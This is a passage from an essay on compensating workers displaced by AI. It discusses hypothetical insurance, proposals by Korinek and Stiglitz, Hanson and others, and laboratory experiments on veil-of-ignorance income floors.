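Parr's prediction depends on there being jobs to retrain for. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* warns that new opportunities may come only after long unemployment, if at all. *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’* considers a future in which machines do most work, paid and unpaid.

Suppose the worker who has 41 after AI displaces her can take a course that costs 10. If she then finds a job at her old wage, she has 61, because her payout stops. If she doesn't, she has 31. With logarithmic utility, the course is worth taking only if her chance of getting a job is more than about 41%. If twenty people compete for five vacancies, each has a 25% chance, and training all of them doesn't create more vacancies. Buyers who foresaw this would want insurance that pays cash rather than training, unless they enjoy learning for its own sake.

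Creating jobs is a better answer to a shortage of jobs, but if AI does the work for less than a person can live on, each new job needs a permanent subsidy. Buyers would then have to choose between a subsidised job and the same money with free time. Some would pay a lot for the job, and others would pay nothing. Dworkin's procedure can still produce an answer, but it may no longer include the retraining and employment policies Parr expects.

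The cash also becomes harder to finance. If the worker's risk of displacement is 80%, fair insurance leaves everyone in her position with 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32, less than the 50 each earned before AI. People who depend on wages can't insure one another if most wages disappear. A higher floor would have to come from the owners' profits.

### People who would have bought something else

A tax that copies the average policy gives many people a policy they would not have chosen. At a price of 0.30 per unit of cover, a worker with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.5 would buy 9 units, one with a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility) would buy 30, and one with a coefficient of 2 would buy 44. Brown notes the economist Marc Fleurbaey's objection that such a tax ignores the separateness of persons.

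Parr concedes that averaging is less than ideal, but sees no obviously better alternative, since no government can find out what each person would have bought. He adds that the government need not copy the average, and could lean towards the more cautious. The loss from averaging also seems small here, since giving all three workers 30 units lowers the certainty equivalent of the boldest and the most cautious by less than 1 each, out of more than 60.

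Differences in how people want to work matter more. Dworkin's policy is based on what people could earn, so someone who can earn exactly the insured income gets no payout if they move to a lower-paid job they prefer, while a more talented person can make the same move and still live decently. Brown thinks many buyers would pay extra for cover based on actual earnings, partly for this freedom and partly to avoid having to prove to an official that they can't earn more. Dworkin replied that equality requires such a policy if people would on average prefer it. AI strengthens Brown's case, because an official can hardly judge what a displaced translator could earn while the jobs that pay keep changing.

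Fleurbaey (2006) makes a more basic objection in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, arguing that people should never bear responsibility for being lucky or unlucky, even when they accepted the risk. On that view, the worker who bought only 30 units still has a claim to more after AI displaces her. Dworkin would answer that she had an equal chance to buy more and preferred to keep the money.

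### Expensive tastes

Some people need more money than others to be equally content. Dworkin would insure them only against tastes they wish they did not have, such as cravings. He thought people could not say what cover they would buy against their other tastes, because without those tastes they would have no basis for choosing. Cohen (1989), in *On the currency of egalitarian justice*, argues that Dworkin's position conflicts with its own motivation, because if justice should make up for disadvantages people did not choose, it should also make up for expensive tastes they did not choose.

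Markovits also rejects Dworkin's argument, perhaps because if buyers can know their abilities without knowing what these will earn, they can also know their tastes without knowing what these will cost to satisfy. A translator's love of translating is cheap to satisfy while customers pay for the work, but becomes expensive when AI does it almost for free.

Dworkin could reply that insuring the translator's income is different from paying her to go on translating, and that others should not have to fund the occupation she loves. But Parr's retraining and job creation also serve a taste, the wish to have a job, which becomes more expensive to satisfy as AI improves. The average policy would cover them because nearly everyone has that wish and would pay to protect it. The translator no more chose her attachment to one occupation than other people chose their wish to work, but her attachment is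 too rare to affect the average policy, so she would get nothing for it.

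## Why can people not buy that insurance now?

Dworkin's insurance market is hypothetical, and most workers who lose their jobs to new technology have no insurance against that loss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) describe an ideal world in which everyone could have bought this insurance in time, then explain what prevents people from doing so in reality.

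### A world in which nobody loses

Two people each earn 50. If AI fails, they will still earn 50. If it succeeds, one will be a founder with 400 and the other a translator with 20, but neither knows yet who will be which. Suppose they agree to pool whatever they get. Each then has 210 if AI succeeds, which anyone at all risk averse prefers to an even chance of 20 or 400. The founder hands over 190 under a contract both wanted, much as an insurer pays out after a fire.

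Korinek and Stiglitz extend this reasoning to a whole society. If everyone could buy insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, the winners from a new technology would compensate the losers as ordinary risk sharing, so everyone would gain from progress and support it. On this view, technology creates losers only because insurance markets are imperfect.

Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that compensating workers, judged before people know their own positions, is a matter of efficiency and not of redistribution. A tax that moves money from the founder to the translator brings incomes closer to what a complete market would have produced. They think that people who oppose such a tax in the name of free markets are judging it after positions are known, and have not understood what people could buy in an ideal free market.

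This is a good reply to that opponent, but the general claim is weaker. Economists usually call a change a gain in efficiency if somebody gains and nobody loses. A founder who never signed a contract and now has to pay 190 does lose. The payment counts as efficient only if we judge people's prospects from behind the veil, and choosing to do so is a moral decision. Someone who rejects veil arguments therefore has no new reason to accept compensation for AI. The same reasoning would also count much of the welfare state as efficient, because people behind the veil would insure against being born poor or sickly.

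Insurance must also be cheap to ensure that nobody loses. At a price of 0.30 per unit of cover, the worker in the previous section insured only half of her loss and had 41 after AI displaced her, less than the 50 she earned before AI. So a technology can leave some people worse off even if everyone bought the policy they wanted.

Korinek and Stiglitz accept that compensation after the event may cost too much to make everyone better off, in which case workers have good reason to oppose the technology. In the example society, the 20 displaced people need 600 in total to regain their old incomes, and the 10 owners could give up 3,500 before falling back to theirs. Compensation fails only if the owners must lose more than about 5.8 for every 1 that reaches the displaced. Under the Floor rule they lose about 1.8, far less than that.

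People who can't buy insurance may try to block AI instead. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote to a human's specification, models a household that receives 70 out of a society's total consumption of 100. AI raises the total to 150, and the household has a 70% chance of getting all of it and a 30% chance of getting only 52.5. Chen's preface warns that the paper's general result holds only without any risk of human extinction, and this example leaves that risk out. A household with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 10 would value the gamble the same as a certain 60, so it would give up to 10 of its 70 to block AI. A household with a coefficient below about 5 would let AI go ahead. These odds favor the household, so only very cautious people would object.

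### What prevents the market

The translator would have needed to insure long before anyone built a useful AI system, perhaps before she was born. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that far-sighted ancestors could have signed contracts for their descendants. But some of those descendants would have to pay. *Intergenerational Insurance* (Lancia, Russo and Worrall, 2024) studies transfers between generations when each generation can refuse to pay what earlier ones promised. Full risk sharing then breaks down, because some people would reject the payments once they were born. More limited sharing can last if each generation expects enough in return from the next. A founder who owed 190 under a great-grandparent's contract would get nothing in return for paying.

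A contract must also describe the event that triggers a payment, and nobody in 1990 could have written a policy against chatbots that translate. Korinek and Stiglitz say that a policy would have to cover any technology that lowers wages, but an insurer would then have to work out whether a translator lost her job because of technology, foreign competition or a recession. They point out that this problem is much easier once everybody knows what engineers have invented. Governments therefore have an advantage, because they can act without having named the invention beforehand.

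Private information is another obstacle. The natural sellers of this insurance are the people who expect to gain from AI, and they probably know more about its progress than the buyers do. If a founder offered the translator cover at a low price, she could reasonably wonder whether the founder knew the product was years from working.

Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that workers know more than insurers about AI in general, but workers do know more about their own jobs. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 5% risk of losing their jobs and the other half have a 35% risk. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone 0.20 per unit of cover. Many of the safer customers leave, so the insurer has to raise the price towards 0.35. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, used people's own estimates of their chances of losing their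 jobs to test whether private unemployment insurance could survive this process, and found that such insurance would lose money at any price. His evidence concerns ordinary job loss, but a translator whose agency has started testing software also knows more about their own risk than an insurer does.

Full cover would also weaken the incentive to work. If the founder and the translator split everything equally, the founder keeps only half of each extra dollar, and if thousands of people share the pool, she keeps almost nothing. Korinek and Stiglitz suspect that this matters less for enormous fortunes. They doubt that Bill Gates would have worked or invested much differently if he had known in advance that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. They don't measure the effect, but if they are right, weaker incentives are a better reason to limit cover paid for from ordinary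 earnings than cover paid for from an AI windfall.

### The premium rises before the loss arrives

Even a perfect policy helps little if people buy it late. The translator earns 50 now and will earn 20 if AI displaces her, so she needs cover of 30. A fair premium equals that cover multiplied by the probability that she is displaced.

| Risk of displacement | Fair premium for cover of 30 | Her income, displaced or not |
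|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 49.7 |
| 20% | 6 | 44 |
| 50% | 15 | 35 |
| 90% | 27 | 23 |

Once her risk is 20%, insurance protects her from falling to 20, but the premium leaves her 6 worse off than if nobody had thought of AI. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that she is first harmed when the risk stops being negligible, and that she would have wanted insurance against the rise in her premium. Suppose there was once a 5% chance of news that would raise her risk from zero to 20%. Her overall risk was then 1%, and a policy bought before the news would have cost 0.3 and protected her from both the higher premium and the displacement.

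A perfect insurance market would have to open while AI still seems practically impossible. But by the time people can define AI clearly enough to write a contract about it, they may already think it has some chance of succeeding. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore think workers would still need redistribution even if insurers began selling fair policies today.

Shares in AI firms offer some protection, because their value should rise if AI displaces workers. In Chen's model, households buy them for this reason, which pushes up their price. The protection is incomplete because households can't buy founders' stakes or shares in firms that don't exist yet. According to Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018), in *Left Behind*, even the shareholders of innovating firms don't capture all the gains from innovation, because innovators can't sell claims on their future ideas. Most workers also have little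 money to invest. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, propose giving every person a stake in productive assets from birth, but acknowledge that ownership would take decades to spread even if governments started immediately.

### Losses that strike together

Korinek and Stiglitz add that even early cover might have been expensive, because insurers charge a lot to cover very large events, even unlikely ones. Fire insurance is cheap because houses mostly burn one at a time. Suppose 10,000 workers each have an independent 1% risk of displacement and buy insurance that pays 30 if they are displaced. The insurer expects 100 claims and will hardly ever receive more than 130, so a premium of 0.39 per worker is nearly always enough to pay them.

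Now suppose AI displaces either all 10,000 workers or none of them, again with a probability of 1%. The fair premium is still 0.3, but in the bad year the insurer has collected 3,000 and owes 300,000, so somebody has to keep the other 297,000 ready. If investors want an extra 5% a year for this, the premium rises to about 1.8, six times the fair price. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reviews the tests that insurers apply to a new risk, which include the randomness of losses, the largest possible loss and how much more one side knows than the other. Mass displacement does badly on all of these tests.

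### Hanson's robot insurance

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a policy that needs no insurer. It starts with a precisely defined event, for example that labour force participation falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before a set date. Someone then splits a broad fund of global shares, bonds and property into two claims. One becomes the fund if the event happens, and the other becomes the fund if it doesn't. Together they are always worth the same as the fund, so splitting it carries no risk.

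Workers buy the claim that pays if robots take most jobs, and investors buy the claim that pays if they don't. If the market puts the chance of mass job loss at 1%, then for every 100 in the fund, workers pay about 1 and investors about 99. Investors earn slightly more than the fund's return if the job loss doesn't happen, but lose everything they put in if it does. The money stays invested throughout, which avoids the cost of keeping reserves idle. A worker's payout doesn't depend on her own job, so it doesn't matter what she knows about it or how hard she works. The price also gives everyone a running estimate of how likely mass job loss is.

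The plan's trigger is so extreme that the displaced people in the example society, where 80 of 100 people keep their incomes, would receive nothing. The plan would also cost more than it first appears. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but this covers only one year's wage, and the loss would be permanent. At a 3% return, replacing $30,000 a year permanently takes $1 million, and insuring that sum costs about $10,000 a year. If robots raised the return on capital to 10%, the insurance would cost $3,000 a year, still a tenth of the wage. Hanson answered a similar objection by saying that workers could build up their coverage slowly.

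Hanson reports that he knows many people who worry about AI but has not persuaded any of them to pursue the idea. He thinks regulations may prevent firms from selling these claims to workers. Commenters on Overcoming Bias suggested other explanations. One thought the danger was too abstract for people who saw almost no effect of AI on their own lives. Another expected such productive machines to make everyone rich, and asked why machine owners powerful enough to let others starve would honour an insurance contract. Hanson replied that owners of capital usually want governments to enforce property rights, and that relying on the goodness of voters seemed riskier. These few comments can't establish why demand is low, but the second commenter's view would be enough to explain it, since people who expect abundance or a government rescue have little reason to buy insurance.

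### Tax rates that rise with inequality

Unlike private insurers, a government can make everyone join and can collect the premium after the event from those who gained. In December 2023 the law professor Ian Ayres and the economists Aaron Edlin and Robert Shiller proposed such a scheme in Project Syndicate, with a law that would automatically raise income tax rates on high earners if inequality passed a set limit. For example, the government could adjust the tax on the top 1% every year so that their share of after-tax income never exceeds its current level.

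In the full article, which Gulf Times reprinted, they admit that the scheme can't give full cover in the worst case. If the top 1% now earn 20% of all pre-tax income and AI raises their share to 100%, an 80% tax on their income would only restore today's pre-tax distribution. Funding the government as well would take a higher rate. They fear that such rates would discourage work, so they would accept partial cover, like an insurance policy with a deductible. They consider this case unlikely, and think that full or nearly full cover is possible in milder ones.

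Limiting top earners' share of income is also a roundabout way to protect the people at the bottom. Suppose the example society held its owners to the 10% of total income they had before AI, and sharing cost nothing. It would tax them at 75%, raise 3,000 and give each of the other 90 people about 33. The displaced workers would then have 53, but more than three-quarters of the money would go to workers whose pay had already risen. Bringing the displaced workers up to 50 would take only 600.

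Ayres, Edlin and Shiller expect the scheme to be protected by the number of people it pays, since politicians find it hard to cut benefits that many people receive. But nobody receives anything until inequality rises. The law would be most vulnerable just before the payments began, when the owners could see that they were about to pay and no one had yet got used to the money.

### Who could pay?

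More recent proposals build on unemployment insurance. A 2025 proposal in AI Frontiers would require every worker, including freelancers, to join an AI displacement insurance scheme, so that people with safe jobs can't opt out. Benefits would depend on a person's past earnings, prospects and need for retraining. Firms that use a lot of AI would contribute more, though this might slow adoption, especially in small businesses.

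Other plans include wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Autor and Thompson describe an American programme that paid half the difference to workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Participants found new jobs about three months sooner than similar workers outside the programme and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. The programme covered its own cost through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. Anthropic (2026), which recommends wage insurance in its *Economic Policy Framework*, notes less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. All these schemes also rely on displaced workers finding other jobs.

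A fund that depends on workers' contributions becomes less able to pay as claims rise. The table shows what happens in the example society if workers earning 80 pay for an income floor of 50, and what share of the owners' income would cover the same cost.

| People displaced | Workers left | Each worker pays | Each worker keeps | Owners' share of income, if they paid instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
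| 20 | 70 | 9 | 71 | 15% |
| 40 | 50 | 24 | 56 | 30% |
| 60 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 45% |

Once more than 45 people lose their jobs, those still working have less than the people they support. The owners can support more people, but the last column assumes that no money is lost in taxing them. At the rate of loss in the Floor rule, supporting 60 people would take 83% of the owners' income.

The table also assumes that each owner still earns 400 however many people AI displaces. AI that could replace most workers would probably produce far more. In Chen's extreme case, total consumption grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while the household's consumption falls from 70 to 35. A 30% tax on the owners would raise the household's consumption to about 246, even with more than a quarter of the revenue wasted. A small windfall can therefore be harder to share than a huge one, because after huge growth even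 a wasteful tax raises enough. After such growth the difficulty is political, because the owners would hold almost everything when the tax came due.

Governments would also have to change what they tax. Anthropic points out that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital, so revenue would shrink as a share of the economy while the need for support grew. A bill that three members of the House of Representatives introduced in August 2026 would make revenue rise with need. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens their models process (the small units of data in which AI companies measure use) or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. These rates apply when unemployment is 5% or less, and increase as unemployment rises above that. The money would create jobs in fields such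 as construction and care. This insurance premium would therefore be highest when the most people need help, and the companies likely to be gaining would pay it. Hanson warns that taxing local winners can still fail if a region loses its jobs to AI that people elsewhere own.

If the loss is widespread and permanent, the payments stop resembling insurance. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes giving displaced workers longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance while the disruption looks temporary, alongside a small cash payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector. If jobs became permanently scarce, the universal payment would grow into an income guarantee. Anthropic likewise suggests moving benefits towards a common minimum as unemployment lasts longer, because it becomes hard to justify paying people for years in proportion to their former wages.

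## Which sharing rules do people choose in experiments?

Harsanyi, Rawls and Dworkin each reasoned about what an imaginary person would choose. In the 1980s Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer began asking real people to choose and paying them according to their answers. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) reported that groups could agree on a rule and strongly preferred a high average income with a floor under individual incomes. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) gives the results of 98 sessions with students in the United States, Canada and Poland.

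### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited five students at a time from university classes and gave each of them a booklet describing four rules for distributing income:

- Make the lowest income as high as possible, which is Rawls's difference principle.
- Make the average income as high as possible.
- Make the average as high as possible, provided nobody falls below a floor that the group sets.
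- Make the average as high as possible, provided the gap between the highest and lowest incomes stays within a limit that the group sets.

The students ranked these rules and had to pass a test on them before practising alone for four rounds. In each round, a student chose a rule, which set the income of each of five classes, and then drew a slip from a bag to find out which class was theirs. They had a 50% chance of drawing the middle class and a 10% chance of drawing the lowest, according to *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026). Students received $1 for every $10,000 of income, and the slip also listed what they would have received under the other rules. The table shows the first practice round.

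| Rule | Lowest income | Highest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | $6,000 | $30,000 | $26,000 |
| Average with a floor of $10,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 | $23,500 |
| Average with a gap of at most $16,000 | $12,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| Highest floor | $13,000 | $25,000 | $19,000 |

After practising, the group had to choose one rule for all five members. They could talk for as long as they liked, and discussions lasted about 25 minutes on average. Anyone could propose a rule that was not in the booklet. The discussion ended only when all five agreed to end it in a secret ballot, and the group adopted a rule only if all five preferred it to every alternative. The researchers then drew a distribution that fitted the rule and put each student in an income class at random. If a group failed to agree, the distribution the researchers drew did not have to fit any rule.

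Students could win up to $40 at this stage, but they did not know which distributions the researchers would draw from. They therefore had to choose a floor without knowing how much it would lower average income, whereas a chooser in the example society can see this in the table.

### What the groups chose

Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked 88 groups to choose a rule, and 81 of them did. The floor rule was the most common choice in every version of the experiment.

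| Version | Groups that agreed | Floor rule | Highest average | Limited range | Highest floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 27 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Losses | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider income gaps | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wider gaps and losses | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No mention of justice | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Real work | 18 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All versions | 81 | 63 (78%) | 10 (12%) | 7 (9%) | 1 (1%) |

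In the versions with losses, each student started with $40 and the rule determined how much of it they would lose. In the versions with wider gaps, the practice rounds had lower bottom incomes and higher top incomes. Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected both changes to make students focus on the worst outcome, but none of these 30 groups chose the highest floor. With losses, 6 of 22 groups chose the highest average, compared with 2 of 35 in the matching versions without losses. This may be because people often take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, but the difference is based on very few groups.

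The seven groups that failed to agree were all in Poland, where the experimenters ended the discussion after five minutes and paid the students after one failed vote. Except for the one group that chose the highest floor, all 14 North American groups in the basic version chose the floor rule, and so did 9 of the 12 Polish groups that agreed. At the time, Poland had a communist government, Manitoba, Canada, had a socialist one, and Ronald Reagan was president of the United States.

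Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that both Rawls and Harsanyi made the wrong prediction. The evidence against Rawls is strong, at least for choices with these stakes, but the evidence against Harsanyi is much weaker. His rule maximizes average well-being, and the students were instead offered a rule that maximizes average *income*. In the example society, a moderately cautious person who follows Harsanyi picks the Floor rule, so many of these students may have been choosing as he expected.

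Later experimenters also found little support for the highest floor. Teng, Wang and Yang's *Justice, What Money Can Buy* lists several more group experiments that required unanimity, including one that compared South Korea with the United States. They say that experiments behind a veil have generally not supported the difference principle, and report that only 9% of participants followed it in a 2005 study by Traub and others, in which people decided individually.

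*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* adapts Frohlich and Oppenheimer's design to groups of AI agents. The agents have no income to lose and may have learned the original results in training, so their choices are poor evidence of what people would do.

### How the menu helped the floor rule

The floor rule was easier to agree on than most of its rivals because a group could adjust it. A floor of zero made it identical to the highest-average rule. If a group asked for a floor higher than any distribution could provide, the researchers used the distribution with the highest floor, the one the difference principle would select. Five students who disagreed about how much to protect the poorest could therefore all vote for a floor and then bargain over the amount. The 63 groups that chose this rule set floors from $2,000 to $24,000, so they differed in how much they wanted to protect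 the poorest.

A range limit is also adjustable, but students mostly disliked the idea of limiting what they could earn. In the version with real work, three of the 15 groups that chose a floor combined it with a range limit.

The practice rounds may also have made the floor rule more appealing. The researchers always gave the rule with the highest average income the lowest bottom income, and the rule with the highest floor the lowest average, which left the floor rule in the middle. People offered two extremes often settle for something in between. The floor rule also looked like a good deal in the first practice round. Compared with the highest-average rule, a floor of $10,000 raised the lowest income by $4,000 and lowered average income by $2,500. Moving from there to the highest floor raised the lowest income by only $3,000 more and lowered the average by another $4,500.

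Frohlich and Oppenheimer admit that their wording could also have influenced students. The booklet described the highest-floor rule as one that considers only the worst-off person, which is accurate but unflattering. They had guessed that groups would combine a floor with a range limit, so they had no reason to favour the floor rule deliberately.

Traub's result suggests that the highest floor is unpopular with other menus too. Whether the floor rule is popular is harder to check in experiments where people pick one distribution from a list, because someone who chooses a distribution with a lowest income of 40 might want a floor of exactly 40 or just a compromise between equality and a high average.

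### What discussion changed

Students ranked the rules several times, so their views before and after discussion can be compared. After reading only the short descriptions, 57% put the floor rule first, 20% the highest average, 13% the range limit and 10% the highest floor. After the practice rounds, the floor rule was still at 57% and the highest average had risen to 26%. After the group's discussion and vote, 70% put the floor rule first and 4% the highest floor.

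The floor rule was the favourite before the discussion, which widened its lead. Of the students who preferred it just beforehand, 6% changed their minds, compared with more than a third of those who preferred another rule. In ten other sessions, the researchers imposed a floor of $9,900 without discussion, and the share of students who ranked the floor rule first stayed at half.

In 56 of the 76 groups that voted unanimously, at least one of the five members voted for a rule they did not privately prefer. A single forceful speaker could change the result. One student argued for the highest average by imagining looking down on society like "some kind of god", and the group agreed, although another member said, "I just hope to hell I don't find myself on the bottom."

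Requiring unanimity can favour the poorest when people already know their places. Teng and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Herne and Suojanen in which failing to agree was very costly. About 60% of participants followed the difference principle when they knew their positions, but few did so behind a veil of ignorance. Someone who knows they are at the bottom has a reason to hold out for more, and the others have a reason to give in. Behind the veil, nobody has a particular interest in holding out.

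Thinking about justice can make people less selfish without bringing them closer to agreement. In a laboratory experiment by Michael Kurschilgen, some participants had to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance before dividing money. According to UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, this made them less selfish, but they also disagreed more because each followed their own idea of fairness more closely. Telling them what their peers had chosen did not reduce the effect. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups had to reach a joint decision, which may matter more for consensus than moral reflection does.

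### When falling below a line costs more

The sums in these experiments were small. In one practice round, a student who drew the lowest income class would have received $1.30 under the highest-floor rule and 60 cents under the highest-average rule. Rawls's argument concerns people who might have to live on the lowest income permanently, which is a far greater risk than receiving 70 cents less.

Teng and colleagues tried to make a low income matter by giving it consequences within the experiment. Participants in Taiwan chose how to divide money between two players before they knew which player they would be. They could give one player 240 and the other nothing, or choose a more equal split. Each 20 that the richer player gave up added only 10 to the poorer player's income, so an equal split left each player with 80.

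Everyone then earned more money by moving on-screen sliders to the exact midpoint, at 30 per slider. In the main version, only players who had received at least 75 in the first stage could see a numerical scale showing the slider's position. Losing the scale represents losing something like schooling, which people need to earn a living later.

Under these conditions, most participants chose 80 each. That choice could make sense even for someone who cared only about money. Equal shares lower the expected first-stage payment by 40, from 120 to 80. But under the most unequal split, each person has a 50% chance of working without the scale. If the scale helps them complete three more sliders, it is worth 90, so avoiding that risk is worth 45 on average. Even when the researchers made losing the scale less costly, more than a third of participants still chose equal shares.

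Teng and colleagues read this as support for the difference principle, but the result supports a floor just as well, because only equal shares kept both players above 75. A person who wanted only a floor of 75 would have made the same choice. The experiment does show that people accept a large loss in average income when falling below some level would ruin their later chances. This suggests that people would want a higher floor for AI's gains if losing work to AI also meant losing their home or their children's education.

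### Living under the rule

People might choose an income floor before knowing their own position, then resent it once they know they are paying for it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested this at the University of Maryland. Eighteen groups chose a rule without knowing what work they would do, and the researchers imposed a floor of $9,900 on ten more. Everyone then corrected spelling mistakes in difficult sociology texts over three rounds. After each round, the researchers taxed the higher earners, topped up anyone below the floor, and asked everyone how satisfied they were.

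Of 105 students, 68 ranked the floor rule first before doing the work and 66 did so afterwards. Average satisfaction stayed at about 3.8 out of 5, and at the end the taxpayers were slightly more satisfied than the people they supported.

The next table gives the average number of mistakes that students corrected.

| Students | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their rule, paid tax | 7.5 | 8.3 |
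| Chose their rule, received support | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Had the rule imposed, paid tax | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Had the rule imposed, received support | 3.2 | 3.1 |

Taxpayers worked slightly better over time whether or not their group had chosen the rule, perhaps because they had practised. Recipients improved a lot only if their group had chosen it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer suggest that taking part in the decision made people feel responsible towards the taxpayers. But only the groups that chose a rule had discussed it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of discussion.

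We also can't learn from this experiment whether a floor lowers output, because every group worked under a rule that redistributed income, so there was no untaxed group for comparison. The floor was low compared with what students could earn. It was $9,900 a year, or about $1.19 per round, while six corrections, roughly the average, paid $4. Only students who made four corrections or fewer needed support, and a fifth correction raised a student's pay before tax to $2.50. A floor that low leaves most people with good reason to work. A generous floor might weaken incentives much more, and we assume it would in the example society.

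*Choosing Inequality* (Wolf and Lenger, 2013) reports an experiment at the University of Freiburg in which participants earned part of their income through work but received a large part as an "inheritance" unrelated to effort. Participants leaned strongly towards equality, but full equality never lasted. Groups accepted large inequalities if the income floor was high, and they wanted some link between effort and income, both as a reward and as an incentive. Inherited income therefore seems to have raised the floor that people wanted without removing their tolerance for differences above it.

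### How high were the floors?

Groups that chose the floor rule had to name an amount in dollars of yearly household income.

| Place | Groups | Average floor | Median floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $10,500 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $11,850 |
| Poland | 9 | $19,733 | $21,600 |

Average floors in North America were close to each other and slightly above the poverty line of the time, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer put at about $10,000. Polish floors were almost twice as high. It made no clear difference to the floor whether students faced gains or losses, or whether the booklet mentioned justice. But a group's average support for redistribution, which the researchers measured with four survey questions, accounted for 44% of the variation in floors. Support and location together accounted for 57%.

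The choice also depends on who is in the group and how it votes. In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, Karpowitz and Mendelberg used a similar design with 94 groups of five at two American sites. Some groups decided by majority and others had to be unanimous. The floors they chose ranged from zero to $50,000 and averaged $27,074. Prices had risen since Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, so these figures can't be compared directly with theirs.

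Under majority rule, mixed groups with more women than men set floors about $3,600 higher than mixed groups with fewer women. This result comes from only 31 groups and just passes a lenient statistical test, so it is suggestive at best. Under unanimity, the difference was less than $100. Political views had a larger effect. Groups with a liberal majority set floors about $8,300 higher than other groups under unanimity, but hardly any higher under majority rule.

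### From a laboratory floor to a society's

Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, argue that such experiments can count as evidence for a moral judgement if the results are robust and the veil keeps people's personal circumstances from influencing their choices. The preference for some floor does well on both conditions. Students' backgrounds did not predict which rule their group chose, and their views on redistribution predicted it only weakly. The same preference appeared in three countries and under several versions of the rules.

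Participants did not agree on how high the income floor should be. Students' politics influenced the amount they chose, and a Polish group and a Florida group that both wanted a floor differed by thousands of dollars. Frohlich and Oppenheimer don't see this as a defect because they think a fair floor has to depend on what a society can afford. People in a medieval village, for example, could not sensibly have chosen $10,000 a year. Still, no experiment so far has found a single floor that impartial people would choose, so a society would have to settle the amount politically.

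It is unclear whether the students wanted a fixed dollar floor or a share of average income. A floor of $11,000 was roughly half the average in the first practice round, where average incomes ran from $19,000 to $26,000, and the Floor rule in the example society also gave about half the average (50 against 95). But the students did not know the average in the distributions they would finally face, and they may have had the poverty line in mind. These experiments therefore don't show whether people would want the floor to double if AI doubled everyone else's income.

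A floor defined by needs might be easier to apply across rich and poor societies. In research by Bauer and others, summarised on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, impartial participants ranked survival first, followed by a decent life, belonging, and autonomy. Such a ranking would help a society decide what a floor should pay for first, but not how many of these needs it should cover.

The samples are another limit. Most participants in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments were in their late teens or early twenties and could expect to earn more than people who never went to university. They might therefore have underrated the risk of being at the bottom, although the salaries they hoped for did not predict their choices. Karpowitz and Mendelberg's participants were aged 18 to 78, with an average age of 28. Before any discussion, 11% ranked the highest floor first and 16% ranked no redistribution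 first, similar to the results for Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students 20 years earlier. None of these studies was designed to compare people who had lost their jobs with people who had not.

It is also unclear whether a choice made by five people would hold in a country of millions. One of the groups that worked for their pay decided to split everything equally because they trusted each other to make an effort. A member said that with fifty million people there was "no way" they would agree to it. In a pilot session, a student who had corrected many mistakes saw that another had found none, and stopped working in the next round. He watched for about a minute, realised that the other student was trying hard, and went back to work. Taxpayers in a large country can't observe the effort of the people they support in this way.

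## Are those choices about fairness or about protecting oneself?

Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose a floor. A student might have wanted one because she could end up needing it, or because she thought nobody in the group should have too little. Neither Harsanyi nor Rawls needed the people behind the veil to care about each other, since even a selfish person who doesn't know her place has to consider every place. The motive matters more once people learn where they stand, because someone who wanted only insurance has no reason to keep supporting the floor if she turns out to be an owner.

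Experimenters separate the motives with two comparisons. The first compares a choice behind the veil with a private gamble that has the same payoffs. In the example society, a person chooses a rule and then draws one of 100 slips carrying the incomes that rule produces, and nobody receives the other 99 amounts. If she picks the Floor rule for both the gamble and the society, self-protection is enough to explain her choice. If she picks a more equal rule only when 99 other people will live on the remaining incomes, she must also care how those people fare. In the second comparison, people choose after they know their positions, so an owner who still votes for a floor can't be insuring himself.

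### The same choice as a private gamble

Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, reported that people shared more equally behind a veil of ignorance than when they knew their position, and that many did so partly because they valued equality, not only to protect themselves from a bad position. The working paper of the same title, Hörisch (2008), gives the design and the figures.

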